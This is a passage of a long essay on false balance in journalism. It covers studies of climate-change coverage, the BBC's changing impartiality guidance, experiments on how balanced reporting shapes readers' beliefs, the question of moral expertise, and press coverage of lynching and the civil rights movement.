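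The Boykoffs also coded how 367 articles covered action on global warming. About 78 per cent gave roughly equal attention to courses ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. The Boykoffs counted this as bias too because, they said, scientists agreed that governments should act immediately and make the measures mandatory. Inkstain (2008), the journalist John Fleck's blog, accepted that the Boykoffs had found real problems in how reporters described the science, but objected that they conflated scientific findings with what ought to be done.

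Fleck's objection is good. A climate scientist can estimate how much a limit on emissions would slow the warming, but has no special authority on how much a coal miner should give up for people who will be born in 2080. The Boykoffs themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought giving both sides equal weight was a fundamental check on bias in political and social stories, and a mistake only when reporters applied it to science. By that standard, much of the 78 per cent was ordinary political reporting. Some of it may still have been false balance, for instance where an article gave equal weight to a doubtful forecast of what voluntary measures would achieve and a well-supported one.

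People still cite the 53 per cent figure as if it described the news today. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, counted 808 citations of the older paper since 2016, many of them used to support claims about current coverage. They then coded 4,856 items published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and found that 2,662 took a position on the causes of climate change.

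| How the article treated the causes | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 (340 articles) | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 (2,662 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity only | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Human activity stressed, or presented as the main cause | 35.3% | 90.0% |
| Human and natural causes given equal standing | 52.7% | 5.6% |
| Human contribution doubted or dismissed | 6.2% | 4.2% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The newer count covers more countries, words the categories slightly differently, and includes letters and editorials, whose writers have no duty to be balanced. But two newspapers appear in both studies, and in the newer one equal treatment had fallen to 6.9 per cent of articles at the *New York Times* and 3.9 per cent at the *Washington Post*. Differences in coding are unlikely to explain a drop that large. Accurate articles were already 92 per cent of the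 total in 2005, so American newspapers seem to have made most of the change shortly before the new count began. An earlier study by Maxwell Boykoff fits this, since it found American coverage still out of line with the science in 2003 and 2004 and closer to it in the next two years. British newspapers showed no significant gap in any of those four years.

The remaining errors were more common in some years and newspapers than in others. Accuracy was lowest in 2010 (82 per cent), after hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015 (96 per cent), the year of the Paris climate agreement. Only 71 per cent of articles in Canada's *National Post* and 73 per cent in Britain's *Daily Mail*, both conservative newspapers, were accurate. In both, articles that dismissed the human contribution were about twice as common as balanced ones. A rule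 against false balance would do little about the dismissive articles, because they present only one side.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that it is time to retire blanket statements about balance in climate coverage. Their evidence supports this for newspapers, but it ends in 2019 and doesn't cover television, radio or online outlets. They also cite research suggesting that opponents of climate policy now argue for delay more than they deny the science. A count of statements about the causes of climate change would not include those arguments.

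Progress on climate may not carry over to other subjects. Davis, in *The Dark Side of ‘Bothsidesism’*, a column for the Society of Environmental Journalists, agrees that false balance is becoming less common but gives formaldehyde as a recent exception. Several scientific bodies had long listed it as a cause of cancer in humans, while the US Environmental Protection Agency put off publishing its own assessment for decades. That delay made the question look more open than it was, and when the agency finally published an assessment that pleased neither side, many American outlets balanced environmentalists against the chemical industry.

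### How the BBC changed its rule

The BBC took seven years to respond to criticism of its climate coverage with a plain instruction. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, published a review of its science coverage by Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London. Jones thought the coverage was good on the whole, but his main criticism was that producers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and so gave marginal opinions more attention than they deserved. They continued to stage debates about whether humans were responsible for climate change after scientists had largely stopped debating the question.

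The BBC responded with workshops for its journalists. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) quotes the BBC Trust's 2014 follow-up, in which the Trust stressed the importance of finding out "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making that clear to audiences. This is weight-of-evidence reporting. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells the assistant to give positions attention in proportion to their support.

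The complaints continued, and several concerned Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who had founded a group sceptical of climate policy. In February 2014 Radio 4's *Today* programme had him discuss that winter's floods with the climate scientist Brian Hoskins. The BBC's complaints unit later found that the programme had not made clear how little scientific support Lawson's view had. In August 2017 he told the same programme that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the presenter did not challenge him. Ofcom ruled in 2018 that the interview had breached its accuracy rule. Unlike the 2014 complaint, which was about the weight given to a speaker, the 2017 complaint was about a false claim that a producer could have checked against the temperature record.

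In the summer of 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denied that it was. Read refused, and wrote in the *Guardian* that the matter was as settled as whether smoking causes cancer. The station replaced him with a virologist who presented a science podcast, and held the debate anyway (Terzian 2025, *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*).

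That September the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, sent staff a briefing on climate change, which the website Carbon Brief published. It acknowledged that the BBC got the subject wrong too often, and told journalists that they didn't need a "denier" to balance a report. It compared such a guest to someone who disputes the score of a football match after the referee has spoken. Journalists could still interview sceptics if they challenged them properly, and the briefing suggested doing so in debates about the speed of warming or about policy.

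The BBC now treated it as settled that humans are changing the climate, but still treated what to do about it as contested. Fleck had drawn the same distinction ten years earlier. The BBC did not have to change its standard, because due impartiality had never required equal time, but it did have to tell its journalists how the standard applied to climate change.

The BBC has been slower to apply the same reasoning to other subjects. Terzian cites research on the 2019 election campaign, when the Conservatives said they were building forty new hospitals. The BBC's fact-checkers used public documents to show that this was untrue and published the finding online. Its main television bulletin reported the claim and then a rebuttal from the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, so viewers heard two politicians disagree about a claim the BBC had already checked.

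### What balanced reports do to readers

These counts and complaints can't show how balanced articles affected their readers. The Boykoffs thought this coverage had misled the public and helped the American government delay action. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) answered that surveys had repeatedly found strong public acceptance that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. Surveys alone can't settle the disagreement, because people choose their newspapers and already have opinions when they read them. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning articles to readers at random.

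Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested the effect of false balance using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. About 320 participants each read one of four articles, which presented claims for and against a link, only claims for it, only claims against it, or an unrelated subject. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines were safe and more likely to think that medical experts were divided. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, planned their experiments using an effect of d = 0.34, an estimate from earlier work on false balance. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and by the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

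A weakness of this design is that participants who see only two opposed experts have little choice but to infer that experts disagree. Earlier results were mixed. Koehler describes an experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which a dissenting expert's comments had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, and another by Jensen and Hurley in which conflicting articles made one of two issues seem less uncertain.

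Koehler therefore gave every participant the exact distribution of expert opinion and tested whether balanced quotations would still distort their judgment. In the first experiments the experts were film critics. For each of ten unnamed films, participants saw a table with the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews, and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Half the films had impressed nearly all the critics, and the other half had divided them. One group saw only the tables. Another also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such.

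The excerpts still led participants to distinguish less sharply between the acclaimed and mediocre films in their estimates. The effect was d = 0.29 in the first version, 0.35 in the second, and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to read each excerpt in order to rate it. The estimates themselves changed very little. In the first version, the average for the acclaimed films fell from 90.0 to 88.4. Participants' general impression of how much the critics agreed changed much more, by about one standard deviation.

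In a second study, with 393 participants, Koehler used statements that a panel of leading American economists had rated. Of the panel, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed that a tax on the carbon content of fuels would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The panel was split on whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs, with 38 per cent agreeing and 36 per cent disagreeing. Adding one comment from each side hardly changed how participants saw the issues that divided the economists. But where the economists nearly all agreed, the comments made participants see less agreement and made them less willing to say that there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

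Koehler's experiments show that accurate numbers don't cancel the effect of two well-matched quotations. But the effects were modest, few participants had strong feelings about the subjects, and Koehler measured their beliefs about experts, not about films or taxes. The experiments also had no group that read the comments without the table, so they can't show how much the table reduced the distortion.

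Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested how false balance affects views of climate change in three experiments. Participants who read statements dismissing climate change gave lower estimates of expert agreement, whether they read them alone or beside statements by climate scientists. It made no difference whether the contrarian was an expert. Other participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement describing the broad agreement among experts. Their estimates did not fall, and in some cases their belief in climate change rose.

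This result looks more encouraging than Koehler's, but the two are compatible. Everyone in Koehler's experiments saw the figures, including the comparison group, so the experiments could still show the harm done by the quotations. A weight-of-evidence statement may fully offset a contrarian's influence and still leave readers with a less accurate picture than the statement alone would have given them.

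Schmid and colleagues tested two remedies for false balance in three experiments with 887 participants, using a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. They found no evidence that having five advocates of vaccination face one opponent, instead of three facing three, helped. Viewers who had read a short explanation of false balance beforehand were less affected by the opponent. Most participants were university students, so the finding may not generalise. Han, Snook and Day (2026), in *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, tried a similar warning with 307 people who read about whether gestures and expressions reveal lies. Scientists largely agree that they don't, and the participants saw figures showing this. Balanced comments still made participants perceive less agreement among scientists, and the warning made little difference.

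It is better for journalists to state what the experts agree on than to hope that audiences will infer it from the number of guests, and it probably helps to make the statement vivid. In one later study by Dixon, Clarke and others, figures about scientific agreement worked better beside a photograph of scientists. The effect of any single correction is likely to fade. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), a four-wave experiment with 2,898 Americans in its last wave, found that accurate reporting made beliefs about climate change more accurate, but that the gains wore off with time and with exposure to sceptical opinion pieces.

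### The inference a balanced report invites

Terzian traces the harm to listeners' reasoning, using an analysis of "bothsiderism" by the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey. A broadcaster presents a claim as controversial, and listeners accept that the controversy exists. They then conclude that the evidence has not settled the claim, and that they should suspend judgment or look for the truth somewhere in between.

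People often reason well when they leave a question open because experts disagree. In Terzian's example, someone finds an unsigned painting among a grandmother's belongings and takes it to two art historians, only one of whom attributes it to a famous painter. The owner knows nothing about art and can't tell which historian is more reliable, so it is reasonable to leave the matter open. Now suppose the owner had read about such a dispute in a newspaper, and the reporter had left out that one historian used a method nearly all other art historians reject. The owner would reason the same way and reach a conclusion the evidence doesn't support.

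The difference lies in what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the state of the evidence. A temperature record is direct evidence about the climate. Disagreement among competent people about the climate is higher-order evidence, because it suggests that the records are hard to interpret. Terzian argues that the Radio Cambridgeshire debate supplied two misleading pieces of higher-order evidence. An invitation from the BBC suggested that Foster was a credible source, and a debate between two credible people suggested that the direct evidence was divided. Both suggestions were false. Disagreement is a sign of divided evidence only if it would probably not occur if the evidence were clear, and a producer who looks for an opponent can find one for almost any claim.

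The listener usually can't see how the producer chose the guests and lacks the training to examine the temperature records. Terzian therefore holds that it can be rational for the listener to draw the false conclusion, and that the broadcaster deserves most of the blame. The BBC did not intend to deceive anyone, but it could foresee what many listeners would conclude from a debate entitled "Is climate change real?", and it had been criticized on this point for years.

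The argument about responsibility is persuasive, but the psychological account looks incomplete. Koehler's participants did not need to infer how far the experts agreed, because the table showed them, and the instructions explained how the comments had been selected. If people were only making a reasonable inference from missing information, supplying the information should have removed the problem. Koehler suggests that people may fail to discount a quotation even when they know it is unrepresentative, move towards the midpoint when they see two opposing views, or feel less sure after seeing a disagreement.

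Familiarity is another possible explanation. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that people give a contrarian claim weight later because they have heard it before. According to the Australian National University's *‘Fuel to the fire’*, a single repetition made a climate-sceptic claim seem truer even to people who strongly endorsed climate science. If familiarity is the cause, a false claim does some harm however carefully a journalist frames it, which is a reason to leave it out when the audience doesn't need to hear it. If the inference causes most of the harm, a reporter can quote the claim safely by saying clearly how little support it has. Imundo and Rapp's results suggest that saying so helps a great deal, though Koehler's suggest that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

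### Whether morality has an equivalent

All these remedies depend on expert agreement that can be measured and is good evidence about the climate. Researchers could identify the relevant experts by their published work and ask or infer what they thought. Several surveys put agreement that humans are warming the planet at about 97 per cent, a figure reporters could print. This agreement was good evidence because the experts had drawn their conclusions from measurements that could have proved them wrong.

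Terzian closes by listing the morality of slavery among the subjects on which misapplied balance misleads audiences. That seems right, since a programme that gave a defender of slavery equal standing would suggest that the question was open. But Terzian's argument concerns factual claims, and extending it to moral claims requires a counterpart to the scientific consensus. The obvious candidate is agreement among people who have studied moral questions carefully.

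*Moral Experts*, a short 1972 article by Peter Singer, argues that moral philosophers are trained to notice bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and have time to think and collect the relevant facts. Singer thought it would be surprising if none of this made them better than average at reaching sound moral conclusions. David Bourget and David Chalmers measured how far philosophers agree by surveying about 1,800 English-speaking philosophers in 2020. About 82 per cent of those who answered the question on abortion considered it permissible in the first three months in ordinary circumstances, and 13 per cent did not. Three-quarters considered capital punishment impermissible. Results like these could be presented in tables like Koehler's.

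The argument is strongest where people who disagree about the foundations of ethics still reach the same conclusion. A utilitarian condemns slavery because it causes suffering, a Kantian because it treats a person as a mere tool, and many religious believers because every human being is equal before God. Their agreement resembles that of scientists who get the same result with different instruments. Defenders of slavery also relied on false claims about the abilities and contentment of enslaved people. On this view, some moral questions are settled for good reasons, and a reporter who treats them as open misinforms the public.

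The main objection is that nobody can check whether moral experts are right. If climate scientists had been wrong about carbon dioxide, temperature measurements would eventually have shown it, but nothing comparable would show that philosophers were wrong about abortion. Their agreement might therefore reflect who chooses to study philosophy more than what they learn from it. American academics in the humanities are mostly on the political left, and a survey of Catholic moral theologians would produce a very different figure for abortion. Philosophers also disagree about the theories they might use to answer moral questions. In the 2020 survey, their support divided fairly evenly among the three main families of ethical theory.

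Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman raised a further doubt in 2012. They gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in varying order, including cases in which one person has to die to save five. The order should not matter, but it influenced the philosophers, even specialists in ethics, about as much as it influenced the other participants. Expertise may still help when philosophers can reflect for longer than a questionnaire allows, but the result undermines the idea that their first reactions are unusually reliable.

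Even a reliable moral expert would be of limited use to someone who merely took the expert's word. Alison Hills (2009) describes a woman who enjoys meat, learns that eating it raises moral questions, and decides that it is wrong because a trustworthy friend tells her so. The friend may be right, but the woman can't explain why eating meat is wrong or recognise the same wrong in a new case. This objection doesn't apply to a patient who accepts a doctor's advice on the dose of a medicine, because the patient only needs to take the right amount.

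The objections rule out using a headcount of ethicists to settle abortion or euthanasia. They matter much less for slavery, because the case against it doesn't depend on trusting a profession. Anyone can follow the arguments, and people who share very little else have accepted them. So a newsroom that refuses to balance a report on forced labour can give its reasons without citing a survey of ethicists. Many moral disputes also include factual claims, and the lessons of climate coverage apply directly to those. For example, records can help show whether legal euthanasia leads doctors to end lives without the patient's request, and a reporter can say what researchers have found.

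Abortion is a harder case than climate change. A newspaper could truthfully report that four in five of the philosophers surveyed consider early abortion permissible. A reader who believes that a fetus has a right to life could accept the figure and still ask what those philosophers know that other people don't. The newspaper would then have to give the philosophers' arguments.

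## Moral questions in the news: lynching and civil rights

In 1892, by the *Chicago Tribune*'s count, mobs in the United States lynched 160 Black people. No serious newspaper would now look for a second side to a lynching. Lowery cites the white press's record on lynching when he questions what editors call neutral, and other critics treat that record as proof that balance can do harm.

Newspapers can mishandle a wrong in several ways, though, and critics often treat these as the same failure. An editor can present the cases for and against the wrong as comparable, omit the wrong or the people who suffer it, or openly argue for it. The first two failures call for opposite remedies. A newspaper that treats the two cases as comparable should give one of them less weight, while a newspaper that omits the victims has to add their side.

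### The *New York Times* and the alleged crimes of the dead

In *Just the Facts*, Mindich (1998) treats balance as one of five components of the American idea of objectivity, and tests it on how the *New York Times* and similar papers covered lynching in the 1890s. On the history programme BackStory (*Reports of Strange Fruit*), Mindich said that the northern elite papers mostly wrote about lynching with horror, but "balanced that disgust" with a sense that African Americans were committing crimes.

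Ian Millhiser quotes several of Mindich's examples in ThinkProgress' *The dark history of how false balance journalism enabled lynching*. The *Times* reported that two men "were hanged last night" and that "their crime was the murder of Mr. Benson Blake". In a report from Jasper, Alabama, it stated that the dead man had tried to assault two white women. Neither report used the word "allegedly". The paper's editorials opposed lynching as a breach of legal process, but one described rape as a crime to which Black people were "particularly prone", and recommended executing convicted rapists and speeding up the courts.

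Mindich is right that a reader of such reports would weigh two wrongs against each other, the mob's and the dead man's. But the reporter repeated the mob's claim that the man was guilty, and nobody spoke for him. The article would have been better if the reporter had applied ordinary balance to the question of guilt and asked the man's family or neighbours what had happened. The *Times* balanced the morality of the case but left out the dead man's side of the evidence, and calling the whole report false balance hides that omission.

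Other newspapers made no attempt at balance. History News Network's *Sociologist says northern newspapers should apologize for how THEY covered lynchings* quotes an 1893 headline from the *Saint Paul Daily Globe* that began "Deserved It All". The *Times* also used the headline "A Brutal Negro Lynched" eleven times from 1880 on.

The largest count of such coverage comes from the University of Maryland, where student researchers sorted a sample of 7,162 articles published between 1789 and 1963 by how each portrayed the mob (McCrea, Rathore and colleagues, 2023, *Newspapers Often Portrayed Lynchings as Justice, Mob Members as 'Citizens'*). In the 1880s more than 55 per cent of the portrayals were neutral, often a bare statement that a mob had taken someone from jail and lynched him. Nearly one in five showed the mob as orderly, and about a fifth presented the killing as justice. Although an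 article could fall into more than one category, these shares are hard to reconcile with McCrea and colleagues' statement that hostile portrayals were the most common kind from the 1880s to the 1920s, at 41 to 48 per cent.

Newspapers in the Midwest and West presented lynching as justice about as often as Southern papers did, and only those in the Northeast did so less often. Many papers outside the South reprinted wire reports, so accounts from the mob's neighbours could reach readers far away. Black newspapers covered the same killings differently. *Lynching and the Press, 1789-1963* (2023) reports that a sample of 714 of their articles tended to emphasise the legal system and court proceedings, and this coverage would tell readers that the dead man had never had a trial.

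### How Ida B. Wells checked the accusations

Ida B. Wells, who edited and co-owned the *Free Speech*, a Black newspaper in Memphis, had believed much of the usual story herself. She later wrote that she had thought lynching was unlawful but that "perhaps the brute deserved death anyhow". In March 1892 a Memphis mob took her friend Thomas Moss and two other men from jail and shot them. The *Times* repeated the killers' claim that the three had ambushed four deputy sheriffs, and got Moss's first name wrong. Wells knew that Moss's grocery had been taking customers from a white competitor, and that the men inside had fired when an armed white crowd attacked the shop. A reporter for a white Memphis paper wrote approvingly of the killings that "everything was done decently and in order".

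Wells began to investigate other lynchings, travelling to the scenes, interviewing witnesses and sending white private investigators where she couldn't easily go. In one case the Associated Press had reported that a mob's victim had raped a girl of seven. Wells found that the "girl" was seventeen and that people had found her in the man's cabin, which suggested a relationship rather than the attack the agency had reported. After she wrote in the *Free Speech* that nobody in that part of the country believed the "old threadbare lie" that Black men raped white women, a mob destroyed her press and she had to leave Memphis for good.

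In *The Red Record*, published in 1895, the year she married, Wells-Barnett also counted the charges behind lynchings. She took her figures from the *Chicago Tribune*, a white newspaper that published an annual list of lynchings with the charge against each victim. Of the 160 Black people on its list for 1892, the mobs had accused 46 of rape, 11 of attempted rape and 58 of murder. The charge was "race prejudice" for six others and "insulting women" for two. Even by the mobs' own account, then, rape was the charge in only 29 per cent of the deaths, or 36 per cent including attempted rape. She chose a white source so that nobody could accuse her of exaggerating, and any reader with back issues of the *Tribune* could check her count.

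The tables recorded what mobs alleged, so they could show that most victims were not accused of rape, but not that the accused were innocent. To show innocence, Wells depended on the cases she had investigated one by one. Her claim that nobody believed the rape charge went further than any of this evidence, but she was careful in individual cases. When a crowd in Paris, Texas, burned Henry Smith alive in 1893, she accepted that he had murdered a four-year-old girl. She disputed only the story that he had also raped the child and torn her apart, and cited people who had seen the body.

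Frederick Douglass, the most famous Black American of the time, had partly believed the standard story too. He wrote to Wells that she had handled the facts with "cool, painstaking fidelity". A *Times* correspondent conceded that her charges were "unhappily true in the main" but accused her of adding things that were not true, and a *Times* editorial called her a "slanderous and nasty-minded mulattress". On BackStory, the historian Nathan Connolly said that caring about Black lives made Wells more effective and more accurate, though not necessarily more objective. If objectivity is a method, he gave her too little credit, because she checked the facts when others didn't. The Centre for Free Expression's *What Ida B. Wells Can Teach Journalists* (2023) puts it better, saying that reporting may begin in political passion but requires an impartiality that goes beyond partisanship.

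Writers who condemned lynching still needed to check the accusations against its victims. In 1901 the social reformer Jane Addams published an essay against lynching in which she granted, for the sake of argument, that the victims had committed the crimes. Addams was right to condemn lynching, but she still passed on the false premise. Wells replied that year in *Lynching and the Excuse for It*, writing that a conclusion based on a presumption instead of the best evidence is "unworthy of a moment's consideration".

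Some evidence supports her belief that publicity would help. Weaver (2019), in *"Judge Lynch" in the Court of Public Opinion*, combined records of lynchings with railway maps and millions of newspaper issues. Lynchings in counties with better rail connections received more coverage over a wider area, and distant newspapers were more critical than local ones. Weaver argues that people near a lynching tended to justify it, while publicity exposed it to audiences who had no reason to do so and let Black Americans dispute the mob's account from a safe distance. He also finds that the risk of exposure may have reduced lynchings, but this result is more tentative because railways changed much in a county besides its press coverage.

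### From silence to a televised debate

Most white newspapers did not follow Wells's example, and for decades they wrote little about Black Americans. Wiener, in *Confrontation, in black and white*, says the white media didn't cover them before the mid-1950s. The *Times*, for example, ran no obituary when Wells died in 1931. It published one in 2018, in a series on people it had overlooked. She received a special Pulitzer citation in 2020, according to Christianity Today's *Tearing Apart the Old Thread Bare Lie* (2026).

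Many white Southern papers openly took sides against the civil rights movement after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. James J. Kilpatrick, the editor of the *Richmond News Leader*, promoted "interposition" on his editorial page, the theory that a state could place its own authority between its citizens and a federal ruling it considered unconstitutional. The *Clarion-Ledger* in Jackson, Mississippi, called the marchers trash in its headline about the end of the 1963 March on Washington.

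On 26 November 1960 NBC put Kilpatrick opposite Martin Luther King Jr. in a live, nationally broadcast half-hour debate on the question "Are Sit-In Strikes Justifiable?" Black students across the South had been sitting down at lunch counters reserved for white customers and refusing to leave. In the transcript, *Debate with James J. Kilpatrick on "The Nation's Future"* (King, 1960), the host gives each man an opening statement and then lets them question each other. In Hallin's terms, NBC had placed the question in the sphere of legitimate controversy.

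King argued that the sit-ins sought moral ends by moral means. Kilpatrick mocked the dispute over "who eats integrated hot dogs" and said the real issue was preserving white "racial characteristics" by keeping the races apart wherever long association might lead to intermarriage. For the rest of the programme he mostly avoided that argument and talked about law. Five courts had recently upheld a shopkeeper's right to choose his customers, and Kilpatrick asked whether King would call off the sit-ins if the Supreme Court agreed. King replied that an unjust law is no law at all. Kilpatrick pointed out that white Southerners who defied the 1954 ruling also believed they were resisting an unjust law, and asked whether King would give everyone the same right to decide. King said he would, if they acted from conscience and without violence, and added that a law is unjust if it degrades human personality.

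Kilpatrick raised a real question, which philosophers still debate. The sit-ins were also controversial with the public. In a Gallup poll the following year, 57 per cent of Americans thought that sit-ins and similar protests would hurt the chances of integration in the South. NBC therefore had more reason to present two sides in a programme on whether the tactic was justified than it would have had in a programme on segregation. But its programme also gave segregation a defender, because Kilpatrick's case against the sit-ins depended partly on his defence of racial separation. The host introduced him by referring to his "award-winning accomplishments" as a writer.

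The programme was weakest on a question of fact. Kilpatrick said the sit-ins had led to riots in one city after another, and that the protests in Chattanooga and Tallahassee had been far from peaceful. King answered that the violence had come from white opponents, not the students. A reporter could have established who had attacked whom in those two cities. The host did not try, so viewers heard both claims without learning which was true.

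It isn't clear whom the format helped, and nobody measured what the audience concluded. Kilpatrick had worried about walking into a "rigged situation", because he had felt outnumbered on an earlier programme with King. Members of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had grown out of the sit-ins, watched together, and some walked out in disappointment. Their adviser Ella Baker thought King had not prepared. King thanked NBC and offered to appear again. Half an hour of national television on equal terms was a gain for a movement that white broadcasters had mostly ignored, even against an opponent who was quicker at debating.

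### Howard K. Smith and the line CBS cut

Six months later CBS had to decide whether its own correspondent could say who was right. Howard K. Smith had taken over a documentary on racial tension in Birmingham, Alabama, from Edward R. Murrow, the network's most admired journalist. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pioneering Newscaster Howard K. Smith Dies* (2002), Smith was the only national reporter present in May 1961 when members of the Ku Klux Klan beat the Freedom Riders, who were travelling by bus to challenge segregation. The police arrived as soon as the mob had left. Smith took three of the injured to his motel, interviewed them, and broadcast hourly for the rest of the afternoon.

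The documentary, *Who Speaks for Birmingham?*, presented both sides. According to Bhamwiki, its interviewees included Fred Shuttlesworth, a Black minister who described facing violent mobs, and Eleanor Bridges, who spoke about the feelings of white residents. Smith wanted to close with a line he attributed to Edmund Burke, that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, though nobody has found it in Burke's works. CBS executives considered the line editorialising and cut it.

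CBS vice-president Blair Clark explained their reasoning in a memo to the staff that June, which *1961. The Debate Over Editorialization at CBS News* (2014) reproduces in full. Clark wanted the news presented fairly and "with balance between opposing views". Under the policy he quoted, analysts could explain causes and consequences, but could not recommend a course of action or make "a normative judgment that one thing is more desirable than another". Smith had written that definition himself, after months of discussion. The Burke line called something evil and urged people to act against it, so it was an editorial by that definition.

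Smith came to think the policy was indefensible when applied to Birmingham. Jessell's *Smith v. Cronkite* quotes Smith's memoir on Bull Connor, the city's police commissioner, and Earl Warren, the chief justice who had written the school ruling. Smith wrote that giving the two men equal weight and stopping there amounted to saying that truth lies "somewhere between right and wrong".

That criticism would be fair if CBS had reported only Connor's version and Warren's, but it also broadcast Smith's account of the beatings and Shuttlesworth's account of the mobs. Although CBS cut the verdict, viewers who learned that the police stayed away until the Klan had finished could form a view of Connor without the words from Burke. An FBI informant in the Klan later testified that the police had promised the attackers fifteen minutes without interference. By making the cut, however, CBS signaled to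 its journalists that they could report a beating in full but had to leave open whether it was wrong.

Smith left CBS that autumn, and accounts of the reason differ. Rubenstein reports in *CBS Parts Ways with Commentator Howard K. Smith* that the announcement cited "a difference in interpretation of CBS news policy". Smith said that William Paley, who ran the network, threw his memo on the table and told him to go elsewhere if he believed it. Jessell adds that Southern stations were putting Paley under extreme pressure, and the Birmingham affiliate had already dropped CBS. But Richard Salant, the head of CBS News, said the final confrontation was over Smith's on-air attacks on a proposal to raise the national debt limit. If Salant was right, CBS was enforcing a general rule against opinion, and the case is weaker evidence of its attitude to segregation than Smith's admirers suppose. Smith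 noticed that within a year other CBS correspondents were using the Burke line without objection.

### The fairness doctrine and WLBT

Clark had given his staff another reason for balance, the risk that the government would require it. Broadcasters already worked under the fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949 and abandoned in 1987. The U.S. Supreme Court summarised the doctrine in 1969 as requiring stations to discuss public issues and cover each side fairly. Stations did not have to give each side equal time, which a separate law guaranteed only to political candidates, and they could broadcast their own opinions if they also aired contrasting ones. The FCC could impose the doctrine on broadcasters, but not on newspapers, because it licensed a limited number of frequencies.

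The television station WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, kept opponents of segregation off the air. The D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966) describes a 1955 complaint that the station had cut off a network programme featuring a lawyer from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and shown a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". A 1957 complaint said that it had broadcast a programme in favour of segregation and refused time for a reply. The FCC found that WLBT had breached the fairness doctrine but called the breaches isolated and renewed its licence. Elsewhere, opponents of integration wrapped a chain around a transmitter before NBC broadcast King's *Interview by Martin Agronsky for "Look Here"* (1957), and viewers in more than thirty-five Alabama counties missed the programme.

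Kay Mills, who wrote a book on the WLBT case, told the rest of the story in Nieman Reports. Medgar Evers, who led the NAACP in Mississippi, repeatedly asked the station for time to answer its programmes. In 1963 it finally let him reply on air to Jackson's mayor. An assassin killed Evers a few weeks later. In 1964 the United Church of Christ trained white volunteers to monitor WLBT's broadcasts, then joined two Black leaders, Aaron Henry and R. L. T. Smith, in opposing the station's licence. Black people made up almost 45 per cent of the population in its main broadcast area.

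The FCC said that members of the public had no standing to object. It renewed the licence for a year on condition that the station obey the doctrine, and argued that WLBT could help resolve Jackson's racial problems if it were run properly. In 1966 the appeals court ruled that representatives of the audience had standing and ordered a hearing, at which the FCC had to examine whether WLBT had given "reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views". The FCC renewed the licence again in 1968, but in 1969 the court told it to look for a new licensee. An interim operator hired William Dilday, the first Black manager of an American television station. After years of litigation, a group with majority Black ownership won the licence, with Henry as chairman.

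The WLBT case complicates the idea that balance protected segregation, because the people who invoked balance in Jackson were civil-rights leaders asking for a second side. A station that followed the fairness doctrine would have broadcast Evers in 1957. Yet the same doctrine gave CBS a reason to avoid judgments in 1961, although it required the network only to let someone answer Smith's line, not to cut it. The doctrine also applied in both directions, so a station that argued for integration would have had to air segregationist views. And it worked slowly. The ruling that took away the owners' licence came fourteen years after the cable-trouble complaint, by which time Congress had outlawed segregation in restaurants and protected the right to vote.

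### What newspapers have apologised for

Several newspapers have since apologised for their coverage. In 2004 the *Lexington Herald-Leader* in Kentucky printed a front-page clarification saying that it had neglected to cover the civil-rights movement and regretted the omission. Its former managers had deliberately played down the protests. In 2009 the *Meridian Star* in Mississippi apologised for largely ignoring the unfairness of segregation.

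Other papers had actively supported racial injustice, rather than just staying silent about it, and later expressed regret. In 2006 the Raleigh *News & Observer* apologised for its part in the white-supremacist campaign of 1898, which ended with an armed mob overthrowing the elected government of Wilmington, North Carolina. The *Richmond Times-Dispatch*, which had absorbed Kilpatrick's paper, expressed regret in 2009 for supporting Virginia's resistance to integrated schools. In 2018 the *Montgomery Advertiser* apologised for its role in justifying and promoting lynching. It admitted that it had often presumed the victims guilty, as the *New York Times* did in Mindich's examples.

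The apologies establish that omission and advocacy happened, but none of these papers apologised for giving segregationists and integrationists equal space. The absence of such apologies doesn't show that this kind of balance was rare. An editor looking through the archive will notice a racist editorial or a missing story at once, but a carefully balanced article still looks like good journalism. Most of the papers that apologised were also local and Southern, while the complaint about balance is mainly about national networks and New York newspapers.

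### The case for detached reporting

*The Race Beat* (2006), by the newspaper editors Gene Roberts and Hank Klibanoff, is the fullest history of how journalists covered the civil rights movement, and makes the best case that reporters' detachment helped it. The book begins with the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who wrote in 1944 that white Northerners knew little about how the South treated Black people and would want change if the press told them. Black newspapers had reported on this treatment for decades, but few white people read them. National reporters first came to the South in large numbers in 1955, to cover the trial of two white men charged with murdering fourteen-year-old Emmett Till in Mississippi.

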